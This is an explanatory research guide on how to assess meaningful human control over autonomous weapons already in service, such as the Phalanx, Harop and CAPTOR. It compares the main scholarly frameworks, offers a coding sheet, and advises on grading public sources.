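# How to identify what keeps autonomous weapons in service under human control

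## Autonomous weapons in service and what human control over them means

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes one or more targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Warships already carry such weapons to shoot down incoming missiles, armies fit them to tanks, and landmines also meet the definition. The dispute about them is over human control, meaning whether people can still determine, foresee, limit and stop the force a weapon applies once it is running. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). At a UN conference in November 2026, the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

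The definition follows *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first issued in October 2025. Several states use much the same wording, and a UN text of September 2026 gives its own characterisation.

### From activation to strike

A person switches on or launches an autonomous weapon. Its sensors then measure its surroundings for signs such as heat, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals. A processor, or just a fuse in a crude weapon, compares the reading with a target profile, which is a generalised pattern for a type of target, such as the radar signature of a warship. If the reading matches the profile, the weapon fires. One application of force against one target is called an engagement.

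None of this requires artificial intelligence. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes target-recognition software that has worked the same way since the 1970s, by checking whether a detected object's signature matches a template in a stored library. The software identifies tanks by shape and height, submarines by sound, and missiles by speed or radio emissions. In 2017, machine learning for target recognition was still confined to the laboratory. Some forces have since adopted loitering munitions (expendable armed drones that wait over an area before striking) with AI-based target recognition.

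The Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships at close range, shows that a target profile can be very simple. Its control system calculates whether a detected object is approaching, whether its predicted path will hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects that are heading for the ship within set speed limits, which the crew can adjust. The system does not check whether the object is a missile, so anything that moves like one would meet the criteria. SIPRI notes that equipment for telling friend from foe is uncommon on guns of this kind.

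The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where, because the user sets only the target profile, the area and the period, and what the weapon detects there determines the rest. For example, the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, flies to an area that its users have chosen, searches for radar emissions and dives on a radar that it detects. Its users know the area and the type of target, but not which radar will be transmitting or who will be standing beside it. A later version, the Harpy NG, can stay in the air for nine hours, during which the scene on the ground can change. The target-recognition software that SIPRI surveyed could not detect civilians near a target, so the weapon would not detect that civilians had arrived.

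### The kinds in service

Mines are the simplest case, and the ICRC calls them "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. A person lays the mine and leaves, and a footstep or a passing ship later sets it off. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) points out that, apart from landmines, autonomy in targeting began at sea and in the air, where there are generally fewer things a sensor could mistake for a target.

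Close-in defences such as the Phalanx protect a single ship or base. The Phalanx can engage fast attack boats as well as incoming projectiles, but the Centurion, a land-based weapon of the same family, fires only at projectiles. SIPRI attributes this difference mainly to the higher risk of wrongful strikes and collateral damage on land. Air defence batteries such as the American Patriot or Israel's Iron Dome use missiles to protect a much larger area. Their radars also identify threats by trajectory and speed, and operators generally enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to define zones where firing is safe. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with some form of automatic air defence.

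Active protection systems defend armoured vehicles as the Phalanx defends ships. A sensor detects an approaching rocket or anti-tank missile, and the system fires a countermeasure at it, too quickly for a person to approve the shot. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, the minimum distance is 10 metres.

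Loitering munitions are harder to classify. In SIPRI's survey, now nine years old, most flew under remote control, and only four operational models, all Israeli, could find and attack targets entirely on their own after launch. International relations scholars Bode and Watts (2023) list Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine among the conflicts in which forces have used loitering munitions with automated or autonomous functions, though the presence of these functions does not prove that anyone used them. When Azerbaijan struck Armenian targets in April 2016 with the Harop, a relative of the Harpy, its forces reportedly kept a person in charge of each attack. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes a similar general pattern, in which operators usually approve the strike but the munitions appear capable of attacking without that approval.

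Several systems that people call autonomous fall outside the definition. A remotely piloted drone such as the Reaper has no one on board, but its crew decides on every shot. A homing missile may guide itself to a target, but its operator has already picked that target. Software that recommends targets to a commander does not fire weapons. The ICRC leaves such tools to a separate discussion, although they raise a similar worry that people may approve whatever the screen shows them.

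Institutions disagree about whether some weapons are autonomous. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each finds an armoured vehicle to attack. The Pentagon regards the weapon as semi-autonomous because a person selected the group, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The ICRC lists sensor-fuzed munitions, the type to which these belong, as autonomous because no person selects the individual vehicle. Both descriptions of the mechanism are accurate, so a researcher learns more from recording exactly what the human chose, and how long before impact, than from the label.

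### Who approves, who can veto

In 2012, Human Rights Watch proposed a classification of these weapons that is still in use. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon applies force only on a person's command. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human *out of* the loop, no one intervenes. A weapon in the first mode is not, strictly speaking, acting autonomously, but many weapons can switch between modes.

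The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, can work in all three. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to carry out the whole sequence alone, including warning intruders through a loudspeaker. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. According to DODAAM, every current user has chosen that mode. Because the mode is a setting, an outsider cannot tell from the hardware which one is in use. SIPRI found 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting. In 50 of them the software only aided a human decision, and 49 could engage targets without direct human involvement. Whether another 31 could do so could not be determined from open sources. The remaining 24 were unarmed or of unknown status.

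Even if we could reliably tell which mode a weapon was in, we would know little about how much control a human had over it. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) borrows an example from earlier writers in which a person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. The person approves every shot without controlling anything. Real crews have more information than this, but they can still misjudge a target. In 1988 the Aegis combat system on the warship USS Vincennes correctly reported that an approaching aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, who were under stress and expecting an attack, still shot down the aircraft, an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board.

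The power to veto can give operators just as little control. A tank crew can shut down its active protection system if something goes wrong, but cannot stop an individual shot because it is over within milliseconds. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) found that as machines took over more of the work, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. They call the operators' roles minimal but "impossibly complex".

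A weapon that nobody supervises may still be predictable. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy introduced in 1979, lay unsupervised, anchored to the ocean floor, and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. CNAS judges that the risk of an unintended strike was extremely low, because the mine ignored surface ships, no civilian vessels operated at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. CNAS is generally sympathetic to American practice, but its reasoning here is easy to follow. People had exercised control beforehand by choosing what the mine would attack and where it would be placed.

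### The rules that a strike has to satisfy

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take steps to spare civilians.

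These rules bind people, and applying them takes judgement about circumstances. No formula determines when civilian harm becomes excessive. An attacker using a rifle or a guided bomb can make that judgement about a known target at a known moment. The ICRC argues that the user of an autonomous weapon has to make it at activation, for every strike that might follow, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. That is feasible only if tight limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

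### How armed forces use these weapons now

According to the ICRC, armed forces already impose limits of this kind. They typically use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, whose legal status is unlikely to change between activation and strike. A school or a lorry, by contrast, becomes a military objective only through how someone uses it. Armed forces use most of these weapons where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The main exception is mines, which armed forces have used with far fewer restrictions. The resulting harm to civilians led states to adopt treaties against them.

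In *Increasing complexity*, written for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) explain why the older defensive systems caused so little alarm. A stationary weapon strikes near a known location, and its operator is close enough to notice when the situation changes. If the target profile is simply a projectile in the sky, the operator can also understand what might trigger the weapon. Operators understand less of this when a weapon roams or has a complicated target profile.

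The ICRC's account is plausible and agrees with SIPRI's findings on individual weapons. But it summarises typical practice without giving counts, and the secrecy around military procedures makes it hard to check. SIPRI found too little public information on rules of engagement to compare air defence systems in detail. "Supervised" also covers arrangements ranging from a battery commander who follows an aircraft on radar to a tank crew with an off switch. The account may not stay accurate, since the ICRC reports growing military interest in swarms, in AI for targeting, and in mobile offensive weapons that would engage more types of target in more kinds of place.

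### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase comes from a dispute over British policy. In March 2013 a minister assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, however, had said that it would be only a small technical step for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, compared the two statements. It argued that someone always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" excludes hardly anything unless it specifies more.

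Article 36 asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks. It required adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects, a positive human action to start the attack, and people who are accountable for the outcome. The words "over individual attacks" mattered because, on this view, control lapses once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh consideration. Others soon used the phrase without those words. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), said that readers could no longer tell whether people were supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. UN drafts from 2024 to 2026 use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves just as much undefined.

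Weapons in service were part of the argument from the start. Article 36 pointed out that ship defences and sensor-fuzed munitions already fired on sensor readings. The case for their lawfulness depended on the operator understanding what the sensor responded to and controlling where and for how long the weapon operated. British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set that area or duration. Two years later, Horowitz and Scharre, who were less critical, wrote that at least 30 countries had supervised autonomous defences and had used them for decades without serious controversy. A definition that ruled those weapons out, they argued, would be impractical and would miss whatever was new. They objected in particular to another campaign group's demand that commanders have full awareness of the target area, arguing that commanders had not had such awareness since the invention of the catapult.

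Bode and Watts studied the same weapons for nearly the opposite reason. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, examined four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft, and concluded that long use had made a reduced human role seem normal. In their view, a standard drawn from accepted practice would write this problem into law. The absence of controversy does not show which view is right. A weapon may attract no complaints because its crew controls it well, or because no outsider has seen how little the crew can do. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about particular weapons and the people who operate them.

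## Turning human control into things that can be observed

Researchers have to infer human control from things they can observe, such as the speed setting on a gun, the time an operator has to decide, or how often a crew rejected a target the computer proposed. Four frameworks published between 2018 and 2021 help them decide which of these to look for. The frameworks are based on different concerns about autonomous weapons, and applying them to the same weapon sometimes leads to different conclusions.

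### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its crew

The most practical framework is in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), from a joint project by SIPRI and the ICRC. It requires anyone who uses an autonomous weapon to be reasonably certain of its effects in the place where they use it, and to exercise their own judgement and intent in each attack. The measures that could meet these two requirements fall into three groups.

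Controls on the weapon restrict the type of target, the breadth of the target profile, the area and period of operation, and the number and type of munitions the weapon can release. They also include fail-safes, such as a function that makes the weapon self-destruct or return if it malfunctions or leaves its area. A narrow target profile is not enough by itself, because a soldier who surrenders gains legal protection at once but still matches a profile based on heat.

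Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon. Forces can declare and enforce an exclusion zone at sea or in the air, and put up barriers and warning signs on land. These measures can fail, as fences and signs around minefields did.

Controls through human-machine interaction concern what operators can see, understand and stop. Researchers can measure the delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response, which ranges from milliseconds to minutes. They can also count the crew. Boulanin and colleagues cite the formula *N*<sub>h</sub> = *N*<sub>v</sub> + *N*<sub>p</sub> + 1, by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with robots. The number of people needed equals the number of vehicles, plus the number of payloads they carry, plus one safety officer, so a single vehicle with one payload needs three people. The formula leaves out how fast the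 vehicle acts, but researchers can compare its result with the size of the real crew.

Stronger measures in one group can make up for weaker ones in another. When many missiles approach a ship at once, people are too slow to judge each one, so Boulanin and colleagues want stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings. An enemy may jam the radio link to a loitering munition, so its users cannot rely on supervision alone and need a fail-safe and a restricted set of targets. But Boulanin and colleagues think weapons aimed at people will probably always need some human supervision or direct control, because a person's legal status can change from moment to moment. They tried the framework on fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and concluded that probably no single combination of measures would suit all of them.

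### What the operator has to understand

Bode and Watts derived three preconditions for meaningful human control from their study of air defence accidents. Operators need a functional understanding of how the weapon selects targets, including its known weaknesses. They also need a sufficient understanding of the situation in which it is about to fire. Finally, they must be able to scrutinise the machine's choice of target, which is easier if they can compare its output with other sources of information. Bode and Watts assume that operators must also be able to abort an attack.

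A formal requirement of human approval achieves little without these conditions, as American law shows. Since 1987 it has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences such as the Patriot use lethal force, but it has never defined the phrase. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with long experience of the Patriot, thinks the army can comply with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

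An examiner could test all three preconditions, for example by asking an operator how the weapon would classify an unusual radar track, or by feeding a false target into a drill to see whether anyone questions it. Bode and Watts treat the preconditions as hard boundaries, so a tightly restricted area of operation would not make up for a crew that failed such tests. Boulanin and colleagues leave more room for trade-offs.

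### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) considered everyone who designs, regulates or deploys a weapon, as well as its operator. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it results from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. Someone with agoraphobia, for example, may see good reason to go into the street and help an injured person but be unable to leave the house, so their decision process does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the same test to a weapon and the people around it, treating them as one decision-making system.

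Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first condition, *tracking*, is that the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Suppose a commander would not strike a place where children are present. The system would have to detect whether children were there, and hold fire if they were. A good record does not prove that a system tracks the right thing. They describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It succeeded because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. To check tracking, a tester therefore changes one fact that ought to matter, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the weapon behaves differently.

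Someone first has to decide which reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave both questions open. They accept that the reasons may be those of the weapon's designers or of legislators rather than the operator's, and that a weapon can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose.

The second condition is *tracing*. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a later paper on the design of AI systems, requires that at least one person who designs or interacts with the system have a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects. That person need not be able to prevent the harm at the moment it happens. A drunk driver may be incapable of steering, but is still responsible for having decided to drink before driving. A pilot who fails to check the cockpit systems before a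 flight may be responsible if those systems later make it impossible to prevent harm. If the pilot did check, but an engineer had overlooked a fault, responsibility traces back to the engineer. For a researcher, tracing means looking for a particular person who understood the weapon and could have decided otherwise, which a signature on an order does not prove on its own.

### Control that varies with the weapon and its use

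The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini gave up the search for a single standard. They use a ladder of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can veto.
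5. A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation.

The proposed default is level 1 or 2 for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions through "if-then" rules about what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, level 4 might be acceptable for a weapon that only defends against objects such as incoming shells and operates in a sufficiently structured setting. Level 3 might be acceptable for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, because a person could still check whether someone had surrendered. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm is a reason to favour level 1 or 2. Level 5 is ruled out unless the area and period of operation are so limited that a human still, in effect, chooses the target.

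Amoroso and Tamburrini want these rules to preserve three roles for people. People must be able to stop a weapon that malfunctions, they must be in a position to bear criminal responsibility, and decisions about life and death must come from a moral agent. The British Brimstone missile shows how much can depend on a weapon's mode of use. An early version had only one mode, in which it searched for its own targets within an area the operator had designated. That was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick out the target with a laser.

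The levels are less distinct in practice than on paper. Bode and Watts, who use nearly the same scale, point out that when an air defence system runs at machine speed, the approval at level 3 becomes the time-limited veto of level 4. Boulanin and colleagues say that a weapon whose operators merely rubber-stamp the computer's choice may be an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled. A researcher should therefore determine the level from timings and from what operators do, since the manual gives only the intended level.

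### A weapon on which the frameworks disagree

Nobody supervised the anti-submarine mine CAPTOR, but Boulanin and colleagues might still accept it. They allow that a weapon directed at objects may not need supervision in some narrow circumstances, if the limits on the weapon and its surroundings make it sufficiently certain that no protected person is at risk. The depth of the water and the choice of target provided much of that certainty. Their doubts would be about the submarine's crew, because they consider attacks on inhabited targets ethically harder.

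The mine fails Bode and Watts's preconditions because nobody was there to understand the situation or question the choice of target when it launched its torpedo. It also fails under the Amoroso-Tamburrini model because it operated at level 5, and a weapon that waits for any submarine to come by is hardly confined to a short period.

Tracing is easy because the people who laid the mine knew what it would attack and could answer for it. Tracking holds only while their reasons stay the same. If a ceasefire began, they would no longer have a reason to sink the submarine, but the mine would still attack unless someone could switch it off.

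The frameworks agree on the facts but differ over whether careful planning counts as control when no one can exercise judgement at the time of the strike. A researcher can record the depth, the target profile and the absence of a supervisor without settling that question.

### A coding sheet

The sheet below combines the four frameworks. Its first four rows are parameters and the other six are processes. Each sheet should cover one weapon, in one mode, in one kind of operation, because the Brimstone, for example, would need different entries for its two modes. For each row, the researcher enters "substantive", "nominal", "absent" or "unknown", with the evidence and its date.

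| What to code | Observable indicator | Evidence that would show it | Sign that it is only nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Sensor readings that trigger a strike; settings the crew can change | Technical manuals, test reports | Civilian objects in the area give the same readings |
| Area and duration | Boundary and time limit in force at activation | Mission orders, system logs | Crews always leave the widest setting on |
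| Engagements and effects | Engagements allowed per activation; type of munition | Loading records, firing logs | The weapon stops only when it runs out of ammunition |
| Fail-safe | Response to a fault, a lost link or an expired limit | Trials with deliberate faults | It works only while the radio link works |
| Keeping civilians out | Exclusion zone, barriers or warnings, with checks on who remains | Navigation warnings, radar and patrol records | Forces issue a warning and nobody checks the area |
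| Approval or veto | What a person does before each strike; seconds available | Timed drills, console recordings | The weapon fires before anyone could read the display |
| Functional understanding | Operators' predictions of what the weapon will do, including its errors | Tests, interviews, training materials | Operators can work the console but cannot say what triggers a strike |
| Situational understanding | Information about the target and its surroundings that reaches the operator | Display layouts, communication records | Everything on the screen comes from the weapon's own sensors |
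| Scrutiny of targets | How often operators question or reject true and false targets | Override logs, drills with planted errors | Operators accept the planted errors |
| Responsibility | A named person who set the limits, understood them and answers for the result | Signed orders, training records, inquiry reports | The person who signed cannot explain the settings |

The column for nominal control matters most where there is a lot of paperwork. An armed force may have an exclusion zone, a trained operator and a signed order for every activation, while its crew accepts whatever the computer proposes. "Unknown" needs a separate entry from "absent" because armed forces keep much of this evidence secret.

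### The sheet applied to the Phalanx

For the Phalanx, open sources give the most information about the parameters. Its target profile, based on speed and path, is a substantive limit, but it would not exclude an aircraft moving like a missile. The gun's range limits the area it can strike, but that area moves with the ship and may be open ocean one day and a busy strait the next. Duration depends on how long the crew leaves the gun in automatic mode. Navies do not normally publish the logs that would show this, so the entry is "unknown". The number of engagements allowed per activation and the gun's response to a fault are also "unknown".

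Boulanin and colleagues report that forces use radar and radio to warn civilian ships and aircraft to stay clear of automatic air defences. Whether this gives substantive human control depends on the location. Far out at sea, a crew can see who has ignored the warning, but near a port there may be too much traffic to check.

The crew has a veto in automatic mode, which corresponds to level 4. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds. In that time an operator has to notice the track, doubt it, find out what it is and stop the gun. Grounds for doubt would usually have to come from outside the gun, such as from the ship's other radars or its operations room. The veto over a single engagement is therefore probably nominal against a missile attack. The decision to put the gun into automatic mode may be substantive, because the crew can make it with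 more time and information.

The remaining rows, on understanding, scrutiny and responsibility, stay "unknown" until someone tests crews or obtains their records. One sheet also could not cover every crew. By 2017 more than twenty states had received over 850 Phalanx guns, according to Bode and Watts, and there is no reason to assume their crews have the same training or orders.

The half-filled sheet already shows where the frameworks diverge. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a veto for the Phalanx as long as it is defending against shells and missiles. But the gun can also fire at small boats, which have people in them. If a navy let it do so without prior approval, their exception for purely defensive weapons against objects would no longer apply. For Bode and Watts, the few seconds air defence crews have to decide are already a reason to doubt that control is meaningful.

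### Measuring before anyone agrees on a threshold

There is no agreement on how much of this is enough. Bode and Watts acknowledge that what makes control "meaningful" is still unresolved, and Boulanin and colleagues warn that writing technically detailed criteria for human control into rules could be counterproductive. A sceptic might therefore conclude that the sheet measures something no one has defined.

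Indicators of human control can be useful before a threshold exists. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) rates eleven state cyber operations from 0 to 1 on five items: how well the state understood the system, how well it could predict the system's behaviour, how well it could override the system, how much time it had to intervene, and how well it could audit the system afterwards. For override, 0 means there is no way to abort, 0.5 means aborting depends on a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 means a designated operator can abort at any time. The paper combines the five scores into a weighted total, giving override the largest weight, 0.30.

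The weights and the pass mark are their own choices, as they admit, but some comparisons do not depend on them. No real operation scored above 0.70 on any item, while a hypothetical well-governed system scored at least 0.85 on every item, so it ranks higher under any weights. Its invented scores are not evidence about real systems, but the arithmetic is still useful. If one weapon scores higher than another on every item, people who disagree about the pass mark can still agree on the ranking. If each scores higher on some items, they have to decide which items matter more before they can rank the two.

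The same work shows the danger of adding up scores. A system with perfect marks on four items but only 0.6 for override would total 0.88, above the 0.875 pass mark that Nayak and colleagues calculate for a target with an 85% probability of being civilian. They noticed this problem and require a separate check of each item. Their rule of giving the lowest score where public reports lack information is less sound. It favours their finding that no real operation passes, because it lowers the scores, although they say it works against that finding. The scores are far enough below the pass mark for the finding to survive fairly big scoring errors, but with weapons as secret as air defences, such a rule could make missing information look like proof that control is missing.

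Other recent proposals do not calculate a total. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on army command, uses a list by Boutin and Woodcock that includes understanding how the system works, monitoring its reliability, defining the rules for its use, and leaving room for legal judgement. The paper concludes that several standard command practices already have these characteristics and give commanders acceptable, though not absolute, control. The items are easy to check, but confirming that a procedure exists does not show that it works under pressure.

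Research on cars offers a way to study weapon operators. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of how people drive partly automated cars with questionnaires and qualitative data to see how drivers' behaviour relates to their sense of control. Studies of weapon crews need both kinds of evidence, because operators may feel in control of a gun that would have fired regardless of what they did.

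*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) objects to the standard of control itself and proposes replacing it with one of command, because it seems paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then restrict them to meet requirements for human control. The paper defines control as direct oversight and intervention by an operator, which is narrower than the definition Boulanin and colleagues use. Under theirs, much of the control over a weapon consists of limits that people set in advance, and these need not make the weapon less useful. The Phalanx, for example, is valuable to navies because it does one narrow task faster than a crew could.

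## Finding out what a weapon can do and how it is used

A navy could fill in most of the "unknown" entries on the Phalanx coding sheet from its own records. An outsider has to work from brochures, official statements, news reports and, in wartime, wreckage and video. These sources often show what a weapon can do but reveal much less about how its crew uses it.

### Choosing which weapons to study

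To find out how common a feature is, a researcher needs a long list of weapons compiled under a fixed rule. A few contrasting weapons are better for finding out why people keep or lose control, and some of them should have uneventful records. If every weapon in the sample has shot down an airliner, the researcher can't tell whether the features they share are also present in weapons that never did. Researchers can find candidates in three public catalogues.

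The broadest dataset is the one SIPRI compiled for its 2017 survey. It contains 381 systems in use or under development in twelve of the largest arms-producing countries. A system qualified if it could do at least one of five things by itself: move, help with targeting, process intelligence, work with other systems or monitor its own condition. These criteria are much broader than the definition of an autonomous weapon, and 195 of the systems are unarmed. SIPRI recorded each system's type, purpose, origin, users, stage of development and autonomous functions. Development was complete for 225 systems and still under way for 131, so anyone interested only in fielded weapons has to filter the list.

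Some weapons that matter for human control are missing from it. SIPRI left out guided munitions, including sensor-fuzed bombs such as the CBU-105 and torpedo mines such as CAPTOR, because mapping them would have required a separate study. It also left out loitering munitions that cannot stay in the air for more than 30 minutes, such as the American Switchblade, which can loiter for only ten. SIPRI's finding that only four operational loitering munitions could attack entirely on their own therefore does not cover the smallest models.

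Bode and Watts chose depth over breadth in their 2021 catalogue of air defence systems. It covers 28 systems that at least sixty states have operated: 11 close-in weapons, 11 area defence systems and 6 defences against ballistic missiles. The selection includes systems from the leading developers and dates back to the 1970s. Bode and Watts deliberately included the Phalanx and Iron Dome, which campaigners had thought acceptable, and three systems that had shot down airliners. This contrast helps researchers study how crews lose control, but a sample chosen this way can't be used to estimate how often they do. Each entry describes the system's users, range, targets, upgrades and automated functions in words instead of codes. Two numbers are rough indicators of human control: how fast the system responds, and how many targets it can track and engage at once.

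In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) catalogued 24 models of loitering munition from ten countries. They wanted to include established makers, newer ones and weapons that had seen combat. Their entries separate autonomous flight, autonomous attack and the operator's role in targeting, which makers' brochures tend not to distinguish. A few of the 24 never entered service, such as the cancelled British Fire Shadow. The catalogue omits Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia has used widely in Ukraine, partly because information was scarce and partly because it may not count as a loitering munition.

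A sensible procedure is to take candidates from these lists, remove any that no force has received, and add mines and guided munitions by hand. Pairs of related weapons are especially useful. For example, the Harpy and the Harop both attack radars, but only the Harop carries a camera that lets an operator see the target.

### What the catalogues found and what they undercount

The most common autonomous function in SIPRI's dataset is movement, found in 277 systems. SIPRI also found targeting functions in 154 systems, intelligence functions in 56, cooperation with other systems in 55 and monitoring of the system's own condition in 42. It suspects that the last figure is too low because newspapers and sales brochures seldom mention self-monitoring. Self-monitoring matters for human control because a weapon that can detect its own faults may also be able to stop itself. If a catalogue doesn't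 list a fail-safe for a weapon, the weapon may still have one that its maker didn't advertise.

Even the most quoted figure, SIPRI's count of 49 systems that could engage targets without direct human involvement, should be checked against the individual entries. According to a footnote attached to the figure, it was unclear from open sources whether the recognition software was connected to automatic firing. The footnote fits the 31 unclear cases much better and is probably in the wrong place.

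In the air defence catalogue, Bode and Watts report a response time of around six seconds for five close-in weapons, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1. The long-range Russian S-400 takes an estimated nine to ten seconds to respond and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. One supervisor who had to consider all 36 in ten seconds would have just over a quarter of a second for each.

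Response time is still an imperfect indicator of how long the crew had to think, because it measures how fast the machine goes from detection to engagement in automatic mode. The crew may have had much longer if another radar picked up the aircraft several minutes earlier, or less time if the aircraft's track first appeared on their display after the computer had classified it.

According to Bode and Watts, all 24 loitering munitions appear to have some automatic navigation, and 14 can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people. Makers advertise most of the 24 as needing a person's approval before a strike, but at least eight also seem to have software that recognises targets or objects. For those eight, a researcher should ask whether the weapon is unable to strike without approval or whether approval is only a setting that can be changed.

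Catalogues also contain small errors. Bode and Watts's breakdown by type gives 8 anti-armour and 13 anti-personnel munitions, but the lists beside those totals contain 9 and 12. The difference is unimportant, and the overall total is still 24, but it is a good reason to count the entries before reusing a number. It is also worth keeping a copy of the entries, because datasets can disappear. Heather Roff's, which coded 18 autonomous capabilities in 284 weapon systems, is no longer on the university website that hosted it.

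### Capability, enabled mode and actual use

A weapon's capability, enabled mode and actual use are easy to confuse. Its capability is what its hardware and software allow, its enabled mode is what its users have switched on for a mission, and its actual use is what happened in a particular attack. A confirmed strike without human approval proves that the weapon can attack alone. Proof of that capability doesn't show that such a strike has happened, because users may never have enabled the mode, or the weapon may have spent a whole mission in automatic mode without firing.

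Sources that appear to contradict each other about a weapon can all be accurate if they describe different modes. SIPRI found that the Harop has a fully autonomous mode, apparently reserved for attacks on air defences, and another in which an operator watches through the camera and can abort until a few seconds before impact. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, may be describing the second mode when it calls the Harop a "human-in-the-loop" system, while some analysts may be describing the first when they say it homes on radars autonomously.

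A weapon's capabilities don't show how it was used in a given attack. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan reportedly flew converted Antonov An-2 biplanes towards Armenian air defences as bait. When the Armenian crews switched on their radars to engage the biplanes, Harops struck the radars. Bode and Watts also describe a video that appears to show a Harop destroying the radar of an S-300 air defence system. The munition may have homed in on the signal by itself, or an operator may have looked at the radar through the munition's camera and approved the strike. For the Harop in 2020, the entry for capability should therefore be "both modes" and the entry for enabled mode "unknown".

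Official statements can blur the same distinction. In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering a question to the British Ministry of Defence, said that in British operations a human authorised every weapon release, including those of the Phalanx. Later British doctrine, which Bode and Watts also quote, describes the Phalanx in automatic mode as able to destroy incoming rockets within "very limited parameters". The statements are compatible if authorising a release includes switching the gun to automatic, but they conflict if it means approving each engagement. A researcher should therefore ask the ministry which act it counts as authorisation and when it takes place.

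### Grading the sources

Most public information about these weapons comes from the companies that sell them. Bode and Watts turned first to makers and defence ministries where possible, because the press may repeat mistakes or deliberate falsehoods. This approach is reasonable for a weapon's weight or wingspan, but makers have strong reasons to distort what they say about autonomy. A witness told a House of Lords committee that makers emphasise autonomy in marketing and play it down when bodies such as the United Nations take an interest.

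The word "autonomous" is not a reliable guide to what a weapon can do. Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" and, in the same sentence, says that it strikes targets designated by an operator. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has observed that the advertised autonomy often consists of steering towards a target that a person has identified. With air defences, "autonomous" sometimes means only that a battery can work when cut off from the wider network. Recording the verb that follows the word, such as "navigates", "tracks" or "selects", and who or what performs the action is safer than relying on the word alone.

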